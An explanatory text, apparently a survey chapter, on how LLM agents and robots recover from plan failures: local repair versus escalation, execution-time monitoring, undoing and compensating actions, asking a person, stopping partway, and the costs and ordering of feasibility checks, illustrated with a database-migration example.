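The fixed jump of two decisions took 120 seconds per problem, about as long as the best network. The two times aren't strictly comparable because they come from different runs, and backtracking took 261 seconds in one and 202 in the other. They still suggest that a fixed jump is worth trying before collecting any training data.

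### Four ways to resume

An LLM agent rarely searches through numbered decisions, but it still has to choose how much of its plan to reopen.

| Option | What the agent keeps | When it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the step | the whole plan | the failure was temporary, or the check wrongly said "no" |
| Rewrite the rest of the current subtask | completed steps and later subtasks | the cause lies in the part being rewritten, or new steps can reverse it |
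| Send the problem up to the planner | subtasks that the change doesn't affect | the cause lies in another subtask or in how the planner split the task |
| Plan anew | at most the lessons from the failed attempt | the cause is unknown, or most of the plan depends on it |

Retrying makes sense if the step depends on chance or on a system that may not have responded. When Sung and colleagues' planner sampled 30 positions for the tenth object in the cabinet, it missed an available position half the time. With 90 samples, it missed one only 10% of the time. But if server C has 500 GB free and the copy needs 600 GB, a retry will fail unless something has changed.

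Rewriting the rest of a subtask allows more varied repairs. The repair prompt in *GraSP* (2026) lists five: adjust the step's parameters, insert a missing prerequisite, substitute another approach, reorder the steps, or skip a step whose goal is already met. For example, an agent that finds a closed folder may only need to insert a step that opens it.

### How well local repair works

*SAGE*, the household planner whose rules block invalid actions, repairs only the subtask that failed and leaves later subtasks unchanged. When a step fails, its code works out the current state from the completed steps and finds the subtask containing the failed step. A language model rewrites the rest of that subtask, and the code checks the new steps. If they break a rule, the model can revise them once, so a repair takes at most two model calls.

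Bui and colleagues tested this by causing one failure in the middle of each task. On tasks it had not seen, *SAGE* recovered with an average of 1.18 model calls, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for three methods that rewrite the whole remaining plan. When longer tasks with several goals were included, *SAGE* needed 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls than those methods. The saving applies only to recovery, since *SAGE* uses about seven times as many tokens overall as a planner that writes its plan in one call.

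Every method recovered from every failure, so local repair must have been able to fix every cause of failure in the experiment. The results therefore show that local repair takes less work when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds. The published algorithm also doesn't check whether later subtasks still work after one is rewritten. For example, if the agent rewrites "save the snapshot" after a failure on A and chooses C, the repair passes, but the copy will no longer fit.

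*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about harder failures. It tests three programs that repair hierarchical plans, in which fixed methods split each task into subtasks. IPyHOPPER first looks for another way to do the failed subtask and moves up a level only when every alternative has failed. SHOPFixer records which steps depend on which conditions, and uses this record to detect failures early and jump back. Rewrite replans the whole task but must reproduce the steps already executed.

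Each test introduced one disturbance, such as a Mars rover losing its data, and allowed five minutes for a repair. On simple satellite problems, IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer repaired every plan, and IPyHOPPER was usually faster because it had less bookkeeping. On the largest rover problem, IPyHOPPER succeeded in 36% of runs, while SHOPFixer succeeded in all of them. Most of IPyHOPPER's failures in the rover tests were timeouts. Rewrite was usually the slowest, although Zaidins and colleagues had to write their own version, which they warn isn't optimized. Their results favor trying a local repair first on small plans and recording dependencies on large ones.

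### When the culprit lies further back

Local repair fails when the decision that caused the failure comes before the part of the plan that the agent may rewrite and the new steps can't reverse its effect. If "copy the database" is a separate subtask, rewriting it can change the copy's destination but not the earlier choice of where to put the snapshot. The repair can still succeed if the agent may add a step that moves the snapshot from C to A. If the snapshot can't be moved, every rewritten version of the subtask will fail.

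Choosing between continuing and starting over, a common approach, doesn't solve this. When the web agent that Aghzal and colleagues tested keeps part of its plan, it continues from its last successful action. In the database example, saving the snapshot on C succeeded, so continuing from the last successful action keeps the mistake. Starting over removes the mistake but also discards the good decisions.

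Song and Cai (2026), in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, measured how misleading the visible failure can be. They generated artificial records of agents' decisions, introduced errors in early steps and let them spread. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to name the step that had caused the failure. It was right 0.7% of the time when it saw only the step with the largest visible error, 24% when it saw the complete record, and 50% when it saw about eight connected steps that an algorithm had selected.

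The first figure is so low partly because the test was designed so that the errors began at earlier steps. The more useful finding is that a complete record gave worse results than a short, relevant one and used more than twice as many tokens. Song and Cai also tested 30 records of real failures in teams of agents. The last visible error was never the original mistake. Their algorithm selected about two steps on average, and these included the original mistake in 80% of cases.

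An agent may also have to revise how it divided the work. Kawabe and Takano arrange their language models in three layers. A global planner splits the task, models in the middle layer assign subtasks to individual robots, and models at the bottom write a planning problem for each robot. If a robot's plan fails, its model outputs either "self", to revise its own part, or "parent", to have the layer above split the task again. The parent has the same choice, and the request moves up until a model accepts it or it reaches the top. The system allows up to five rounds of planning.

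In one example, a robot had to put a tomato in a fridge, but the fridge was closed. The system added a subtask for a second robot to open it. That robot then stood in the way, so the system revised the plan again to move it aside, and the third plan worked. The solution needed actions from the second robot, so revising only the first robot's actions would not have produced it.

Kawabe and Takano report that success fell from 84% to 25% when a single model replaced the hierarchy, but they didn't separately test the choice between "self" and "parent". A failing agent may make this choice badly because it sees mainly its own subtask. In the *LLM³* experiment, models sometimes kept adjusting a failed action when the mistake lay earlier. Where code can identify the decision that caused the failure, it is safer to let code decide how far up the hierarchy to send the problem.

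Going back to a chosen point can also work better than continuing or restarting. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the three approaches on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Agents that continued from their current state stopped making progress earliest. Agents that restarted with notes from earlier attempts completed more tasks, and those that returned to a checkpoint they selected completed the most. Returning to a checkpoint also requires a way to undo the changes the agent has made to files since then.

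### A rule for escalation

The following rule is an inference from these results, and none of the experiments tested it as a whole.

1. If the failure could be temporary or due to chance, retry the step within a small fixed budget. If the check found a definite obstacle, skip this.
2. List the earlier decisions that contributed to the failure and find the most recent one. If it lies in the current subtask, rewrite the subtask from that decision onward.
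3. If it lies in another subtask, send the explanation to the lowest planner that controls both that decision and the failed step. Keep the decisions that don't depend on the change.
4. If the list is empty because no earlier decision matters, stop replanning and report what would have to change.
5. If there is no reliable explanation, try one local repair, then move up one level at a time.
6. After any repair, check the whole remaining plan, including the subtasks that stayed the same.

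*SAGE*'s figures help show why one local repair is usually enough in the fifth case. If a local repair takes 1.18 calls and a full replan takes 2.87 to 3.71, trying the local repair first saves calls on average when it succeeds more than about 32% to 41% of the time. This assumes the agent can recognize a failed repair without another call and the full replan works.

Suppose 60% of failures have a local cause and a repair fixes 80% of those. The first attempt then succeeds 48% of the time, so it is worth making. If it fails, the probability that the cause is local drops to 23%, and a second, independent attempt would succeed only about 18% of the time. The agent should then revise the decision one level up. Designers can estimate the first two percentages from their agents' logs.

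When the agent has no program that can identify the faulty decision, a language model can narrow the search in two stages. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* that identifying the exact wrong step in a single pass is unreliable. Their system first has a model choose a range of steps that probably contains the cause. It then compares short summaries of the saved states in that range and picks the latest one without the obstacle, since going back further would discard useful work. The complete system, which also carries lessons over to the next attempt, raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods they compared it with.

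## Detecting failure during execution, then undoing, asking or stopping

A plan can pass every check and still fail when the agent carries it out. Some facts stay hidden until the agent acts. Server C may have 900 GB free but reject any file over 500 GB, and its status report does not list that limit. Other facts change after the check, for example if a colleague moves 400 GB of logs to C while the agent is saving the snapshot on A.

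A plan rejected during planning wastes only computation, but a wrong action during execution can lose data or money, and some wrong actions can't be undone. An agent therefore has to notice failures early and stay able to undo its actions for as long as it can.

### Planning in the now

In *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now* (2011), Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez propose that a robot should start acting before it has finished planning. The robot writes a short abstract plan, commits to it, and then works out and executes the first step before planning the second in detail. They argue that detailed planning far ahead is mostly wasted because a robot can't predict exactly what its actions will do.

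In their main example, a robot must wash object A and put it in a storage room. The abstract plan has two steps, "wash A" and "place A in storage". The robot plans the first step in detail, finds that B and C are in the way, moves them aside, puts A in the washer and runs it. Only then does it plan the trip to the storage room, starting from A's actual position in the washer. It discovers that D blocks the path, so it puts A down, moves D and picks A up again.

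As in other planning hierarchies, this keeps each search small. In the largest test, a simulated house with six rooms to clean and tidy, the robot made 169 plans, none longer than seven steps, and executed 65 steps. The method saved little when the robot had to swap two blocks, because neither block can reach its place until the other has moved.

The danger is that the robot may carry out the first step in a way that blocks a later one, as when the database agent puts the snapshot on C. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez try to choose steps that are *serializable*, which means that however the robot achieves the first, it can still achieve the rest. If this fails, the robot plans again in more detail and undoes earlier work where necessary, so it must be able to undo that work. They call this condition *static connectivity*. If $R(s)$ is the set of states the robot can reach from state $s$, then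 $s$ has static connectivity when

$$R(s) \subseteq R(s') \quad \text{for every } s' \in R(s).$$

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez prove that a robot will eventually reach any reachable goal, perhaps after detours, under two conditions. The robot must always be able to reach every state that it could have reached at the start, whatever it does, and the most detailed description of its actions must be right. The guarantee doesn't extend to their program, which tries only a few of the infinitely many possible positions.

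A household mostly meets the condition, since a robot can move a misplaced object again. The database task doesn't, because the agent could delete the original before a copy exists, and no later action would restore the data. Only the deletion causes this problem. If the software withholds the delete tool for the original until the copy is complete, the agent can correct any bad placement by removing a file and saving it elsewhere. Planning in the now is then safe for everything up to the deletion.

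Even a mistake that can be undone may waste work, such as when the agent has to save a 400 GB snapshot twice. *Foresight and Reconsideration in Hierarchical Planning and Execution* (Levihn, Kaelbling and colleagues, 2013) therefore adds a way to look ahead at later steps to avoid short-sighted choices. The robot also monitors its beliefs about the world during execution and replans selectively when it finds a poor choice or a new opportunity.

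### Why the deletion comes last

The database agent should delete the original only after verifying the copy. A damaged copy can have the right file size, so the agent should compare checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, and run a few queries on the copied database. If users keep placing orders during the ten minutes of copying, the copy will lack the latest ones, so someone has to pause changes to the database or transfer the new records before the deletion.

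The snapshot on A may not fully reverse the deletion, because it contains only what the database held when the agent saved it. Unless somebody has tested that the snapshot restores a working database, the agent should treat the deletion as permanent.

In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the state that preceded it. *POLAR* (2026) applies this idea to agents that call tools. Its software works out a recovery sequence before a risky action and shows it to the person who must approve the action. Working out the recovery steps first is a good habit even without special software, because an agent that can't name them needs stronger evidence before it acts.

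Coding agents cause harm often enough to justify checking for failures during execution. Al Hasan and Biswas found 547 confirmed safety failures by coding agents among 16,586 issues, as summarized in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026). Of these failures, 326 were of high or critical severity, and more than 65% happened during ordinary work, when the agent was fixing a bug or setting up software. The figures can't show how often agents fail, because people rarely file an issue when nothing goes wrong.

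### What to do after each step

After each step, the agent should check whether the step had its intended result, because a tool's report of success is only weak evidence that it did. After the copy, for example, the agent should check whether a complete and readable database exists on C. The agent then has six options.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | the result is confirmed and the next step's preconditions still hold | the test was wrong |
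| Retry | the fault looks temporary | the action happens twice |
| Revise the plan | another way forward exists from the current state | the new plan keeps the original mistake |
| Undo | a completed step blocks the rest and the agent can reverse it | the reversal is incomplete |
| Ask | a person has information, permission or an ability that the agent lacks | delay, or a misunderstanding |
| Stop | no safe option remains | half-finished work stays behind |

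Retrying after an error can repeat an action that already succeeded. A payment service may take the money and then lose its connection before it confirms, so the agent sees an error and pays again. The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the agent sends with a request and reuses when it retries, so that the service can recognize the repeat. Without one, the agent should check whether the payment went through before it tries again.

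*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the same intervention rescues some runs and disrupts others, and that agents succeed more often when a separate component decides whether to intervene. If the result is merely unclear and the next step is easy to undo, continuing may be better than intervening.

### How web agents fail, and how their judge errs

Aghzal and colleagues measured failures separately for planning, execution and replanning. They used small, inexpensive models, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current agents, but comparing the three stages is still informative. The table gives results for gpt-5-nano. Where the format of the plan matters, the results are for plans written in ordinary English.

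| Layer | Problem | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | steps with no counterpart in the human plan | 29.4% of the model's steps |
| Planning | human steps that the model left out | 4.2% of human steps |
| Execution | actions that changed nothing on the page | 34.2% of actions |
| Execution | jumps to a page that doesn't exist | 32.0% of direct jumps |
| Execution | actions outside the required website | 16.7% of actions |
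| Execution | the same action more than three times | 10.4% of failures |

Execution was the larger problem. Even with plans based on human annotations, gpt-5-nano completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of plans and succeeded at 36.4% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. In one run, an agent had to select a particular amusement park from a menu. It tried three times and only reopened the menu between attempts, and the website rejected the selection each time.

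The way an agent expresses its actions also affects how often they are invalid. When gpt-5-nano had to write out each action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it chose from a numbered list of actions available on the page. The list works as a feasibility check on single actions, though Aghzal and colleagues observed that an uncertain model then tends to pick an arbitrary valid action instead of inventing an action.

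One round of replanning improved gpt-5-nano's success substantially but helped Gemini 2.5 Flash very little. The revised plans looked less like the human ones. For plans in PDDL, the share of human steps missing from the model's plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. This increase is probably less serious than it looks, because the prompt told the model to leave out completed steps if it kept the old plan.

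Aghzal and colleagues also checked 50 of the LLM judge's verdicts on subgoal completion by hand and agreed with 41 (82%). With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could be from about 69% to 90%.

The published figure also combines the two kinds of error, which have different consequences. If the judge wrongly marks the copy as failed, the agent wastes ten minutes making another, but if it wrongly marks the copy as successful, the agent deletes the only good version of the database. A designer should therefore measure false successes separately and use code, such as a checksum comparison for the copy, to verify any result that an irreversible action depends on.

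### Acting in order to find out

An agent can sometimes discover a hidden problem by running an experiment before committing to a plan. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, give the example of a robot arm that always ends up a fixed distance to one side of where the agent sends it. An agent that only reacts to failure keeps adjusting its plan but assumes the controls are accurate. Their system, InfoSeeker, prompts the model to test its assumptions first, for instance by moving the arm to several positions and measuring where it ends up. It then uses a second prompt to summarize the findings for the planner.

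Fang and Ke compared InfoSeeker with four other LLM planners on simulated tasks with hidden faults or missing information. Each attempt could take up to 100 steps. The table shows InfoSeeker's success rate, then the best other planner's.

| What the agent doesn't know | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The arm misses by a fixed distance | 80% / 6% | 22% / 12% |
| The robot's controls are reversed | 46% / 18% | 44% / 8% |
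| The paint container is dirty | 80% / 60% | 78% / 76% |
| The paint labels are wrong | 14% / 6% | 36% / 10% |
| A block may be in storage, one stack to build | 62% / 22% | 34% / 20% |
| A block may be in storage, several stacks to build | 34% / 36% | 26% / 50% |

The abstract reports a gain of 74 percentage points, but only the top left-hand result matches that figure. Most of the other gains are much smaller, and with several stacks GPT-4o did far better without InfoSeeker. When nothing was hidden, InfoSeeker was about as good as the best alternative. Experiments therefore seem most useful when the agent is wrong about how its actions work, and less useful when planning is the hard part.

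The database agent could write a tiny file to C and delete it. This would confirm its write access but not reveal a limit on file size. A better experiment is to reserve 600 GB on C before saving the copy, as many file systems allow. If the reservation fails, the agent finds the obstacle in seconds instead of ten minutes. If it succeeds, nobody else can take the space in the meantime. Any such experiment must be easy to reverse, which rules out sending a customer a trial payment.

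### Leaving some checks until the robot acts

Some checks are more accurate during execution than before it. Suppose a robot must drive to a table and pick up a cup. A planner can compute an arm movement for the exact spot where the robot should stop, but the robot will stop a few centimeters away, and the movement may no longer work. In LLM-PAS, which Guo, Pi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models with Refined Prompting*, the planner assumes that such a movement exists. The robot checks this with its sensors after it arrives, and tries other values if the first ones don't work.

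The robot also explores before it reports a failure. If the cup isn't at the position given in the plan, the robot searches the rest of the table. If it doesn't find the cup, it can report "the cup is not on the table", which gives the planner much more information than "no cup at this position". Guo and colleagues claim that, with suitable settings, the robot reports a failure only after a thorough search, though such a search doesn't prove that no option works.

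In Guo and colleagues' system, a language model writes a new goal for the planner when the robot can't solve the problem itself. They prompt the model twice, first with only a description of the problem to get a solution, then with the available actions and surroundings added to get a formal goal. With GPT-4, the goals were effective in 100% of trials with a missing object, 96% with a blocked action and 100% with an object whose state had changed. With a single prompt containing everything, the rates were 70%, 44% and 100%. These rates come from experts judging the goals on 20 scenarios, without a robot executing them. Guo and colleagues showed the full system in only two demonstrations, one with a cube that someone had moved to another table and one with a bowl that was already full.

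Postponing a check is sensible if the answer will be more accurate later and the robot can still change course. Waiting until after the deletion to check whether C has room for the copy would be reckless. A software agent can often check twice, once early to rule out hopeless plans and again just before the action.

### Calling a person

Replanning can't help an agent that can't do any of the available steps. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) gave two robots 25 minutes to collect six pieces of trash, with one picking up the items and the other carrying them away. When an action failed, the language model directing the robots could retry it or call a remote operator, who took control of the robot, solved the problem and described in words what had changed. The model then updated its plan.

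Across 12 participants, the robots collected an average of 1.6 pieces with help on request, none on their own, and 2.7 when a person controlled them throughout. Without help, a robot would drop an item, fail to notice, and keep searching for it on the table. The difference between help and no help is too large to be due to chance. The difference between help and full human control could be due to chance with so few participants, although the gap was wide for the harder items, at 0.66 pieces with help and 1.5 with full control.

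Every participant in the experiment used full control first, then help on request, and then watched the autonomous robots, so practice may have affected the results. Hasegawa and colleagues also didn't test the operator's report separately from the physical help, but the report probably matters. If an administrator responds to a request by freeing space on A and moving the snapshot there, an agent that doesn't learn of the move will look for the file on C. People forget to mention things, so a software agent should reread the state of the system after anyone intervenes.

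Asking also depends on noticing the failure. The robot that didn't detect that it had dropped the bottle had no reason to call for help. A vague request can also bring the wrong kind of help. Some participants typed advice when the robot needed someone to take over the controls. The database agent should say what it tried, what blocked it and which change would be enough, such as another 20 GB on A.

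### Undoing work in software

Actions are easier to undo in software than in a kitchen. A *snapshot* or *checkpoint* saves a state that the system can return to. A *transaction* groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A *compensating action* offsets something the agent can't erase. For example, the agent can cancel a flight it has booked, possibly for a fee.

A checkpoint restores only what it contains. If an agent sends an email and its files and memory are then returned to an earlier state, the email stays sent but the agent loses its record of sending it, so it may send it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a remedy called ACRFence, which logs irreversible effects and consults the log whenever the agent returns to a checkpoint.

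*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool calls by whether the agent can reverse them. It carries out reversible actions immediately, such as booking a refundable flight, and compensates for them in reverse order if the task fails. It holds back irreversible ones, such as emails, until everything else in the transaction has succeeded. The recovery test ran GPT-4.1 on 30 customer service tasks, and each tool call had a 30% probability of failing. In a separate test, something had gone wrong and the right behavior was to send no email.

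| Method | Tasks completed without leftover effects | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Return to a checkpoint and replay | 53% | 200 |
| Compensation only | at most 7% | 400 |
| No protection | at most 7% | 500 |

With only 30 tasks, the difference between 57% and 53% is too small to be meaningful, so the evidence for choosing Atomix over checkpoints is the email result. Every method also sent all 500 emails it should have. But Atomix's protection depends on correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately labeled the email tool as something other than irreversible, 300 of the 500 wrong emails went out. Holding an action back also works only if no later step needs its result, such as a reply to the email. And if a transaction ends with two irreversible actions, the second can fail after the first has gone through.

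These mechanisms add little running time unless they have to copy a lot of data. Mohammadi and colleagues report an overhead of microseconds per tool call. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had an agent work on a temporary copy of its files and discarded the copy after a failure. The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume afterwards in all 15 tests, although these covered only five scripted scenarios. By contrast, copying the 400 GB snapshot at 1 GB a second would take nearly seven minutes. The designer also has to describe every tool, which took about 17 lines of code per tool in Atomix.

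Compensation is harder to get right. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs every tool call outside the language model. If a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it compensates for the completed calls, starting with the latest, and tells the agent what it has undone. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the other two had to be canceled. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs. SagaLLM, a system that plans the whole task and its compensating actions in advance, succeeded in one. An ordinary agent failed every time, with or without instructions on how to recover. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, all four versions failed all three runs.

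Three runs are far too few to rank the systems, but they show that agents that could easily make two bookings could not cancel them. In these runs, RAC used a language model to identify which tool reverses which. A designer can specify the pairs by hand instead, although Perera and colleagues didn't try this on the flight task.

Compensation needs a limit, just as retrying does, because it can get out of control. In another test by Perera and colleagues, an agent had to schedule jobs on machines that had broken down permanently. RAC ended all three runs properly, in about a minute each. When SagaLLM ran without limits, it replanned ten times, carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions and used five million tokens before it gave up. The researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code, so the original might behave differently.

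If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This default is dangerous because a tool that deletes databases has no compensating action either. It is safer to treat an action as irreversible until somebody has specified how to reverse it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) makes a related criticism of SagaLLM, which relies on compensating actions being available and on the earlier state being recoverable.

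### Stopping partway

If nothing else works, the agent should stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tests agents that may quit at any point. The agent chooses from $\mathcal{A} \cup \{a_{\text{quit}}\}$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of ordinary actions. Choosing $a_{\text{quit}}$ ends the task with a message that the agent can't proceed safely. The agents worked in ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools so that mistakes harm nobody. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored each run for safety and helpfulness.

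The experiment found that selective quitting makes agents safer. Language models both simulated the tools and scored the results, so the experiment is better evidence that agents will quit when given the option than of how much harm quitting would prevent on real systems. How much helpfulness a designer should give up for safety depends on the task. An agent that quits too often is a nuisance when it sorts photographs, but the extra caution may be well worth it when the agent moves money.

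Quitting partway, unlike declining at the start, leaves the agent's earlier actions in effect. The snapshot still takes up 400 GB on A, and two travelers still have flights for a trip that a third can't join. If the agent paused changes to the database before copying it, quitting immediately would leave users unable to save their work. When an agent quits, the software around it should lift such pauses, undo what it safely can and give a person a list of everything that remains.

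## What the checks cost and in what order to run them

If an agent compared tools, validated its plan, rehearsed it in a sandbox and tested the result of every step just to rename a file, the checks would take far longer than the work. Which checks are worth running depends on five kinds of overhead.

| Cost | In the database example | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and maintaining the description | someone writes down what copying requires and updates it when a quota changes | the number of tools and how often they change |
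| Running the check | tokens or computing time | the number of tasks |
| Delay | the move starts later | the number of tasks and of people waiting |
| False rejections | the agent reports that the files don't fit, although A and C would work | the number of feasible tasks |
| Infeasible plans that pass | the agent copies for several minutes until C is full | the number of infeasible tasks |

A check is worthwhile if it reduces the harm from infeasible plans by more than it adds to the other costs.

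### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a share $q$ of all tasks is infeasible. A check catches a share $d$ of those, and each catch avoids a loss $L$. Running the check costs $c$ per task, including the delay. It also wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the feasible tasks, at a loss of $V$ each. Leaving aside the work of writing it, the check pays on average if

$$c + (1-q)\,f\,V < q\,d\,L.$$

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with missing tools, GPT-5.5 stopped on 76.5% of the infeasible tasks. It used about 1,300 tokens when it stopped and 6,000 when it carried on and failed, so stopping early saved about 4,700 tokens. The average saving per infeasible task was therefore $0.765 \times 4{,}700 \approx 3{,}600$ tokens. By these rough figures, a check that uses 1,000 tokens on every task saves tokens overall only if more than about 28% of the tasks are infeasible.

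This estimate is approximate and ignores false rejections. Cheng and colleagues recorded both token figures while the model was instructed to judge feasibility first, so neither figure measures what an agent uses without a check. They also counted these tokens only on infeasible tasks, so the number of tokens the check adds to a feasible task is unknown, and the 1,000 used here is an assumption.

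The same calculation gives very different results for other models.

| Model | Infeasible tasks caught | Tokens saved per catch | Share of infeasible tasks at which a 1,000-token check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.5% | 4,700 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.6% | 6,500 | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.1% | 7,100 | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.7% | 2,200 | 60% |

GPT-OSS-120B catches nearly as many infeasible tasks as GPT-5.5, but its failed runs are so short that stopping them early saves little. If 7.5% of tasks are infeasible, as on the desktop benchmark OSWorld, a check for GPT-5.5 saves tokens overall only if it uses fewer than about 270. A check that compares two lists in code uses no tokens.

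Handing the check to a separate planner can reduce or increase token use. With Qwen3.5-122B as planner, the pairs stopped after 1,200 to 1,300 tokens, about half of what that model used alone. GPT-5.5 used 1,300 tokens alone but up to 2,600 when it planned for another model. Three of the eight pairs that Cheng and colleagues tested used more tokens than the planner model did alone, although they conclude that a planner does not increase the tokens needed for early stopping.

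False rejections raise the break-even point. Suppose the check also rejects 2% of feasible tasks, and each mistake wastes the equivalent of 20,000 tokens because a person must notice it and restart the task. The check is then worth running only if at least about 35% of tasks are infeasible.

### When failure costs more than tokens

Tokens are often the smallest part of what a failed run costs. Suppose 1,000 tokens cost one cent and each failed run wastes $25 of someone's time. With GPT-5.5's catch rate and no false rejections, the same check pays for itself even if only about one task in 1,900 is infeasible.

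At these prices, false rejections cost more than running the check. If the check rejects 2% of feasible tasks and each rejection takes $5 of a person's time to sort out, the average cost is ten cents per feasible task, ten times the price of the tokens. The check then breaks even if about one task in 175 is infeasible. Designers should therefore try to reduce false rejections before shortening the check's prompt.

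When an infeasible plan would destroy data worth $100,000, the check breaks even if about one task in 700,000 is infeasible. But if one task in a thousand produces such a plan, a check that misses 23.5% of them still leaves an expected loss of $23.50 per task, enough to justify a second check or a change that makes the action reversible. The true miss rate may be higher, because the 23.5% comes from tasks with missing tools, and an agent may be worse at noticing that a backup is incomplete.

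How much a delay matters depends on the setting. A twenty-second check is harmless before a job that runs overnight but may be unacceptable while a customer waits on the phone. The designer can include delay in $c$ by estimating what a minute of waiting is worth.

### Paying for the description

Writing the description is a fixed cost, so it pays only if the agent uses the tool often enough or a failure would be serious enough. Suppose that describing one tool takes three hours at $80 an hour, and keeping the description current takes another hour each month. The agent uses the tool for 1,000 tasks a month, of which 2% are infeasible. The check catches 80% of these, and each catch saves $10. It saves $160 a month, or $80 after maintenance, and repays the initial $240 in three months. With 400 tasks a month, it would save only $64, which is less than the cost of maintenance, so it would never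 repay the initial $240.

Line counts, such as *SAGE*'s 250 or *Atomix*'s 17 per tool, are a poor guide to how long the work takes, because much of it is finding out what a tool requires. A designer can write in seconds that a file must fit on the server, but may need an afternoon to discover that the server rejects files over 500 GB. The designer can get a better estimate by timing the work on the first few tools, starting with those that the agent uses constantly or that can do lasting damage.

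### How false rejections add up

A judge that wrongly rejects 3% of valid steps sounds reliable. If it checks every step separately and its errors are independent, it rejects a valid ten-step plan with probability

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%.$$

For 50 steps the figure is 78%. To keep false rejections of ten-step plans below 5%, the judge must wrongly reject no more than about 0.5% of valid steps.

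The agent can propose another plan after a rejection, which helps if the judge's errors are independent. The judge would then reject three valid ten-step plans in a row only about 2% of the time. But a judge may make the same mistake every time. If it wrongly treats the copying tool as unable to write to server C, it will always reject the only workable plan in the database example, which copies to C.

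One remedy is to run a second check whenever the judge rejects a step. If the judge objects that C is full, code can look up the free space. Suppose the second check wrongly confirms one in ten of the judge's false alarms. The false-alarm rate then falls from 3% to 0.3% per step, and from 26% to 3% for a ten-step plan. The second check adds little work, since a valid ten-step plan triggers it only 0.3 times on average. But the pair catches fewer real obstacles. If each check independently recognizes 90% of them, the two together reject only 81%.

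### Which check to run first

When an agent has several checks and stops at the first rejection, the order affects the average cost. Suppose check 1 costs $c_1$ and rejects a share $p_1$ of plans, while check 2 costs $c_2$ and independently rejects a share $p_2$. Running check 1 first costs $c_1 + (1-p_1)c_2$ on average, and the reverse order costs $c_2 + (1-p_2)c_1$. Check 1 should therefore go first if

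$$\frac{c_1}{p_1} < \frac{c_2}{p_2}.$$

Running independent checks in increasing order of the ratio of cost to rejection probability gives the lowest average cost. This is true for any number of checks, because swapping two adjacent checks that are in the wrong order always lowers the average.

Suppose looking up permissions takes 0.1 seconds and rejects 10% of plans, while a simulation takes 20 seconds and rejects 40%. Dividing time by rejection rate gives 1 second for the lookup and 50 seconds for the simulation. Running the lookup first takes $0.1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18.1$ seconds on average, and running the simulation first takes $20 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \approx 20.1$ seconds. The lookup-first order is faster because the simulation takes 200 times as long but rejects only four times as many plans.

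Real checks differ even more. In *Learning Motion Feasibility from Point Clouds in Cluttered Environments*, Ansari, Arthi and colleagues (2026) timed a motion planner and a trained predictor on the same grasps for a seven-joint robot arm. The table includes their figures and those for other checks. The figures come from different tasks and computers, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable.

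| Check | Running cost |
|---|---|
| *SAGE*'s rules in code | 0.008 milliseconds per plan |
| Ansari and colleagues' predictor | under 10 milliseconds per grasp |
| Their motion planner, when it finds no path | 754 milliseconds per grasp on average |
| Li and Dantam's infeasibility proof, six joints | about a minute per movement |
| Trace2Env, a language model imitating an environment | 18 to 46 seconds and $0.20 to $0.39 per step |

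Some quick checks reject only plans that a later, slower check would also reject. Such a check is optional, and it saves time only if $c_1 < p_1 c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the times the quick and slow checks take and $p_1$ is the fraction of plans the quick check rejects. The permission lookup takes 0.1 seconds and rejects 10% of plans, so running it before a 20-second simulation saves an average of two seconds of simulation per plan. A language model check that takes five seconds and rejects 20% of plans adds time overall, because it saves only four seconds of simulation on average.

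Several circumstances can change the order. If two checks tend to reject the same plans, the designer should count the later one's rejections only among plans that passed the earlier one. A check may also have to run after another because it needs that check's output, as when a simulator needs complete arguments for every tool call. If reducing delay matters more than saving computation, the agent can run the checks at the same time and stop as soon as one rejects the plan.

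### Predictors trained on past failures

Quick first checks are especially useful in robot planning because a motion planner usually takes longest when there is no path. Wells, Dantam and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Feasibility for Task and Motion Planning in Tabletop Environments*, found that their planner spent most of its time attempting impossible movements. They trained a classifier to predict whether an arm could move one box past another, using only the boxes' sizes and positions. A prediction took a few milliseconds, while the motion planner could search for 30 seconds before stopping.

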